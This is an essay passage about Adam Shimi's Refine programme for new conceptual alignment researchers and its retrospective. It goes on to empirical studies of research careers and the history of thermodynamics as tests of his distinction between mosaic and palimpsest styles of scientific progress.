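Shimi tried some of these ideas in Refine, a programme he ran at Conjecture from August to October 2022 for people who might become conceptual alignment researchers with new agendas of their own. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for it, and the five participants received a stipend, travel and housing. Shimi thought existing programmes relied too much on mentors with established agendas, because newcomers who learn the field from such a mentor also absorb the mentor's view of what the problem is. Refine's mentor was Shimi himself, a generalist who was supposed to see the strengths and faults of almost any approach.

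The first two weeks were for reading and discussion. In week one the participants studied productive mistakes, epistemological vigilance, and the distinction between mosaics and palimpsests. By mid-August they had begun to publish posts. For the remaining ten weeks, Conjecture planned a loop much like the process that produces palimpsests. A participant would develop an idea, then discuss with Shimi its assumptions, its failings and what was interesting about it as a productive mistake. If they saw a good way to improve it, the participant would start again from the questions the discussion had raised. Otherwise the participant would write up the idea and move on to a new one. Shimi also worried that constant judgement would make participants anxious, so he planned to evaluate people only when selecting them and after the programme had finished.

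Shimi assessed the programme in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (24 November 2022). Refine had aimed for researchers with radically different agendas, and by his count none of the five participants met that goal. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches, and one was still developing an idea. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping the research community grow), and the fifth wanted to gain more skills before working directly on alignment. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which Shimi found exciting. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

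Shimi attributes the failure to not optimising for the target, starting with recruitment. Conjecture had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, so the applicants were alike in many ways. He says there was no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist.

He also thinks the programme should have selected more strongly for people who wanted to start on conceptual alignment immediately, could tolerate the difficulties of independent research, generated their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these traits overall, but each needed to improve on at least one. The group mostly discussed two of Shimi's own frameworks and gave feedback on ideas. In hindsight, he would have started with explicit exercises, a survey of existing research, and an effort to find as many holes as possible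 in the participants' models of the problem.

He also came to doubt the goal of creating new researchers, because it left the hard questions, such as what needs to happen for alignment to succeed, for those researchers to answer later. He thought this could make sense for someone with no ideas of their own or with plenty of time, but he had a research plan and considered himself a worse field-builder than most people already doing that work. He planned no second cohort. SERI MATS, a larger programme that pairs newcomers with established mentors, was growing quickly, and Shimi had shared material with its organisers on productive mistakes and on how untidy most scientific progress has been.

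A commenter on the productive mistakes post had already agreed that the field needed varied approaches, but warned that pushing for variety directly could produce wacky ideas from people who had abandoned principled thinking too early. In the commenter's view, variety should come from many people thinking carefully about the problem.

More than a year after Refine ended, another commenter, who had talked to Shimi about it, called his verdict a bit harsh. This commenter argued that even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a new direction, that most of its successes would be variations on current approaches, and that by this standard two of the five participants had done well. A second person in the same discussion suggested asking established researchers whether the participants were on their way to promising new directions. Shimi had planned something similar, and five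 researchers had agreed to evaluate at least some of the output. His retrospective mentions praise and criticism from alignment researchers but gives no systematic results.

Neither verdict is much evidence about mosaics and palimpsests, because Refine was not set up to test the distinction. All five participants learned it, along with several other ideas, so there was no comparison group. A radically different agenda could take either form, and nobody has reported which form the 25 posts took. Three months is also a short time for work that Shimi himself says matures slowly. The cohort was also tiny, so even if each participant independently had a 20% chance of producing a radically new agenda, which would be an impressive rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of them did.

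## Which pattern has science followed?

Nobody has counted how many innovations have been mosaics and how many palimpsests, so the question Shimi left open has no direct answer. Galenson noted in a working paper that nobody had yet systematically studied how important his two kinds of innovator had been in the sciences. Researchers have instead measured related things, such as how mathematical a work is or how often a scientist changes topic.

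### Nobel laureates in economics

Weinberg and Galenson (2019), in *Creative Careers*, studied 31 Nobel laureates in economics, all born in or before 1926 and publishing mainly in English. To find each laureate's most important work, they grouped publications by year and added up the citations each year's work received between 1980 and 1999. They treated the year with the most citations as the laureate's best. They also identified every year whose citations were at least two standard deviations above the laureate's own yearly average, which gave 78 peak years in total.

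They then scored the main work from each peak year. They sampled up to 19 evenly spaced pages from each work and counted the equations, the pages with proofs or formal assumptions, and the references to specific places, periods and industries. Equations, proofs and a mathematical appendix raised the score, and specific references lowered it. Paul Samuelson scored high with a book that derived a general theory from the analogies between existing theories. Robert Fogel, who spent decades collecting evidence on American slavery that overturned his original view, scored near the bottom.

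This test is fairer than Galenson's classification of painters, because someone counting the equations in a book should get the same number whether or not they know when its author peaked. The most conceptual laureates did their single best work at about 31 and the most experimental at about 54, a gap of 22.7 years.

The gap shrinks to 12.9 or 10.5 years with dates that two other economists had worked out, largely from biographies and autobiographies. Nearly all of the change is at the experimental end, where the estimated age falls from 53 to 42 or 43. One possible reason is that researchers cite the late book that sums up a long investigation, while biographers look for the years when the ideas took shape, so the two methods date different versions of the same palimpsest. Fogel's most cited book, for example, came out in 1989, when he was in his sixties.

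Weinberg and Galenson also checked whether laureates changed their style over time. Stable differences between people explained 71.6% of the variation in the scores, and age explained 1.1%. With only about 2.5 works per person, differences between people would appear to explain roughly 39% even if scores were assigned at random, but the laureates were much more consistent than that. On average, almost 15 years passed between a laureate's first and last peaks, and the score moved towards the experimental end by only 4.5% of the full range. Jan Tinbergen, who shared the first economics prize, moved further than most. His first three peaks were fairly conceptual and his later work was more experimental.

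Weinberg and Galenson scored works, as Shimi would want, and found that if you know the author, you can predict a lot about the style of their next work. This counts against Shimi's view that people are too quirky to classify. Shimi may still be right about researchers in general, since a study of 31 laureates in one discipline can't settle that.

The study can't show which pattern is more common or more successful either. It scores the laureates by ranking them against each other, so about half land on each side of the middle whatever economics as a whole is like. It also leaves out economists who worked in the same ways and failed.

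Equations are also weak evidence of a structure fixed in advance. Wentworth and Lorell's paper on natural latents would score as highly conceptual, even though they had just replaced their definition from the year before. Conceptual work can also score as too experimental. Weinberg and Galenson class an economist who mainly tests hypotheses formulated beforehand as a conceptual innovator, but the many places and dates in a paper testing such hypotheses on French wheat prices would move its score towards the experimental end.

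### Exploring before focusing

In a much larger study, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) analysed the careers of 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors. They examined what people had been doing just before a hot streak, a period when someone's work has much more impact than usual. They measured impact by citations for scientists, auction prices for artists and audience ratings for directors.

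For scientists, they linked two papers by the same person if both cited at least one source in common, and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. They measured how widely someone's work was spread with normalised entropy:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i, and n is the number of papers. If a scientist writes six papers, two on each of three topics, H is log 3 divided by log 6, or 0.61. Six papers on one topic give 0, and six on six different topics give 1.

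The chemist John Fenn worked on many subjects before his hot streak, and his score for that period was 0.55. During the streak he concentrated on electrospray ionization, which gives large molecules an electric charge so that instruments can weigh them, and his score fell to 0.25. He won a Nobel Prize for that work in 2002. The score for Jackson Pollock's paintings also fell, from 0.59 before his drip period to 0.25 during it.

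To find out whether such cases were typical, Liu and colleagues compared the real careers with copies in which the streak began at a random time. Scientists' topics were more varied than expected before a streak and much less varied once it had begun. A streak was more likely than the baseline to begin when a period of exploration gave way to a period of focus, by 19.2% for scientists, 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. It was less likely than the baseline to begin when exploration did not lead to focus, or when focus did not follow exploration. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is modest. If the baseline chance were 10%, an increase of 19.2% would bring it to about 12%.

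Scientists usually did not settle on the most recent, most cited or most popular of the topics they had explored. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that people weigh several possibilities before choosing one. Scientists also tended to explore in small teams and exploit in large ones. That would suit a mosaic, since work is easier to divide among many people once its structure is explicit.

This resembles Shimi's suggestion that a mosaic may need a palimpsest first, but entropy measures how many topics someone works on, while a palimpsest involves revising earlier work. Christiano spent years rewriting proposals with one aim, and if those papers cited the same sources, they would count as focused work under this method. A researcher who wrote three unrelated mosaics would count as an explorer. Testing Shimi's suggestion would require checking whether the papers before a streak replaced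 each other's definitions and the papers during it kept them.

The result is also only a correlation. A scientist whose new paper attracts money and collaborators has good reason to stay with its topic, so success may produce some of the focus. The pattern held when Liu and colleagues accounted for career stage and differences between individuals, but they say outside forces may still play a part. Their sample leaves out people whose careers were too short to analyse.

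### Thermodynamics from Carnot to Clausius

The statistics don't show which parts of a theory later researchers kept, but a single case can. Shimi had already written about a good example, the origin of thermodynamics, in *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*, a series of posts from a two-month training in how to study research methods. He wanted to know how the French engineer Sadi Carnot got so much right while believing a false theory of heat.

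Carnot published his book on heat engines in 1824, when the usual view was that heat is an indestructible fluid called caloric. On this view, an engine works like a water mill. Heat does work as it falls from a hot furnace to a cold condenser, and none of it is used up.

Carnot's main theorem is that all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, and that no other engine working between them can do better. A reversible engine is one that can also run backwards, using work to move heat from cold to hot. Its efficiency doesn't depend on whether it uses steam, air or alcohol vapour, which surprised Carnot's contemporaries.

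In *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics*, Carnot's proof starts by supposing that some engine is more efficient than a reversible one. Say it gets 10 units of work from 100 units of heat, while the reversible engine gets 8. The better engine could then drive the reversible one backwards, using 8 units of work to return all 100 units of heat to the furnace. Each cycle would produce 2 units of work from nothing. Carnot took such perpetual motion to be impossible, so no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one.

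In *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics*, Norton (2022) traces the idea of reversibility to a theory of machines by Carnot's father, Lazare. Lazare argued that machines are most efficient when their parts do not collide, and that such motions can be reversed. The analogy should have failed for heat. Inertia can keep a balanced machine moving, but heat does not flow between two bodies at the same temperature, so a perfectly reversible engine would have to change while staying in equilibrium. Norton calls this idea internally contradictory, yet physicists still use it.

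Shimi thought caloric might also have been a fruitful mistake. Steam engines of the time turned less than 5% of their heat into work, so the difference between the heat going in and the heat coming out was hard to measure. *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Réflexions'* (2025) makes this point and suggests that the belief in caloric was lucky, because it led Carnot to compare the engine to a waterwheel.

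For the next 25 years, the few people who took up the theory built on it. Émile Clapeyron put it into mathematical form in 1834 and introduced the graph of pressure against volume that textbooks still use (De Oliveira, 2025, *Reflections of Sadi Carnot*). In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based an absolute temperature scale on the theory. He had not been able to find Carnot's book and knew the theory from Clapeyron's paper.

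By then Julius Mayer and James Joule had established the conservation of energy, so Carnot's picture could not be right. If an engine turns some of its heat into work, less heat must come out than went in. In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius divided Carnot's principle into two claims. He rejected the claim that the same amount of heat comes out as goes in, but kept the claim that the work an engine gets from each unit of heat it takes in depends only on the two temperatures.

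The theorem survived, but it needed a new proof. In the same two-engine example, the better engine now takes in 100 units of heat, does 10 units of work and gives off 90 units of heat. Those 10 units of work can drive the reversible engine backwards. Because that engine is 8% efficient, it delivers 125 units of heat to the furnace and draws 115 from the condenser. Energy is conserved and no work is left over, so this is not the kind of perpetual motion Carnot ruled out. But 25 units of heat have moved from cold to hot with no other effect. Clausius needed a new principle to rule that out, and it became the second law of thermodynamics.

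The mathematics changed as well. Suppose that one reversible engine passes its heat down to another. In Carnot's theory the same heat goes through both engines, so the work they do per unit of heat adds up. In Clausius's theory the lower engine gets only the heat that the upper one gives off, so the fraction of heat that reaches the bottom is the product of the fractions that each engine passes on. As de Oliveira shows, this leads to a temperature scale on which the heat given off, divided by the heat taken in, equals the cold temperature divided by the hot one. An engine working between 400 and 300 degrees on this scale takes in 100 units of heat, gives off 75 and does 25 units of work. Heat divided by temperature is 0.25 at both ends. Clausius used this ratio to define entropy, which passes through a reversible engine undiminished, as Carnot believed heat did.

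Carnot did not expect his theorem to survive without the caloric theory. *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work and a mathematical theory* (2013) quotes him as writing that denying the conservation of heat would "overthrow the whole theory of heat". Clausius denied it, and the theorem still held. So an author can state a structure explicitly and still be wrong about which parts of it the results depend on.

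Carnot himself had privately come to doubt caloric. *A simple model for Carnot heat engines* (2008) quotes notes he never published, in which he calls heat "another form of motion". They appeared in print only in 1878, long after his death and too late to influence Clausius.

Whether thermodynamics looks like a mosaic or a palimpsest therefore depends on the period one examines. From 1824 to 1849 it looks like a mosaic, because Clapeyron and Thomson added to the structure Carnot had laid down. If the period extends into the 1850s, it looks like a palimpsest, because Clausius replaced the theory of heat at its centre. Even his revision is hard to classify, since he also replaced the proof but kept the theorem and the engine cycle. Anyone counting mosaics and palimpsests across the history of science would have to choose a period for each case, and could get very different totals by choosing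 longer or shorter ones.

It is also unclear how much we can learn from a success like Carnot's. A commenter on Shimi's essay suspected luck. Perhaps a thousand people had each tried an idea with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, in which case the plausible failures would be at least as instructive as the success. Shimi replied that there are far too many possible ideas for guesswork to succeed, and that nobody had rediscovered Carnot's result in the 25 years when few people read him. The commenter answered that if people produced ten such ideas a year, the average wait for a correct one would be a century. On those figures there is a 78% chance that 25 years would pass without a rediscovery, so the gap is little evidence against luck. Shimi's point about the number of possible ideas is stronger. Even a one-in-a-thousand idea is far better than a random guess, so something must have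 guided Carnot to it. Finding out what guided him would require comparing him with people who had similar guidance and failed.

### Shimi's later work on method

While he was running Refine, Shimi complained that Karl Popper, Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend had all looked for a few simple rules that would hold for every science. Popper's rule was to give up a theory once the evidence contradicts it, but Shimi thought Copernicus and Galileo would have been wrong to follow it when they argued that the Earth moves. He also gave an example of a method that depends on its setting. Physicists often assume that an unknown function will turn out to be simple, which usually works in physics, but Shimi saw no reason to expect it to work for advanced machine learning or social processes. If he is right, the best mix of mosaics and palimpsests should depend on a field's subject matter as well as its stage of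 development. Physicists, for example, can commit to a structure early because a simple guess is so often correct.

In a reply collected in *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*, Shimi adds that researchers can sometimes do without a standard activity because they are in a different phase of the problem. This fits the sequence Liu and colleagues found.

In autumn 2024 Shimi renamed his blog *For Methods*, a reply to Feyerabend's book *Against Method*. His post *A Methodologist's Apology* explains the blog's purpose. Following the philosopher Mark Wilson, he argues that most problems are too complicated to solve directly, so people rely on shortcuts. A shortcut works only if the problem has a regularity it can exploit. Cooks can ignore exact quantities because most dishes tolerate it, but bakers can't. Shimi thinks this is also why physicists often fail when they apply their methods to other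 fields.

The essay does not mention mosaics or palimpsests. In 2022, Shimi had predicted that he would soon find the distinction inadequate and either build something new on it or replace it. Regularities are a more ambitious idea because they are meant to explain why a method works, not only describe the shape of the results. But if researchers can identify a regularity only after a method has succeeded, the theory will fit every outcome without predicting any. Shimi says he is still far from a full theory.

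Shimi borrows Jimmy Koppel's term "citrus advice" for advice that people use before anyone knows why it works. The term refers to the Royal Navy's cure for scurvy. Lemon juice worked, but nobody knew that vitamin C was the reason, so people later switched to limes and sailors fell ill again. Advice to explore widely and then concentrate is in much the same position. Liu and colleagues' data give it some support, but until someone knows why the sequence works, nobody can say which research problems it won't work for.
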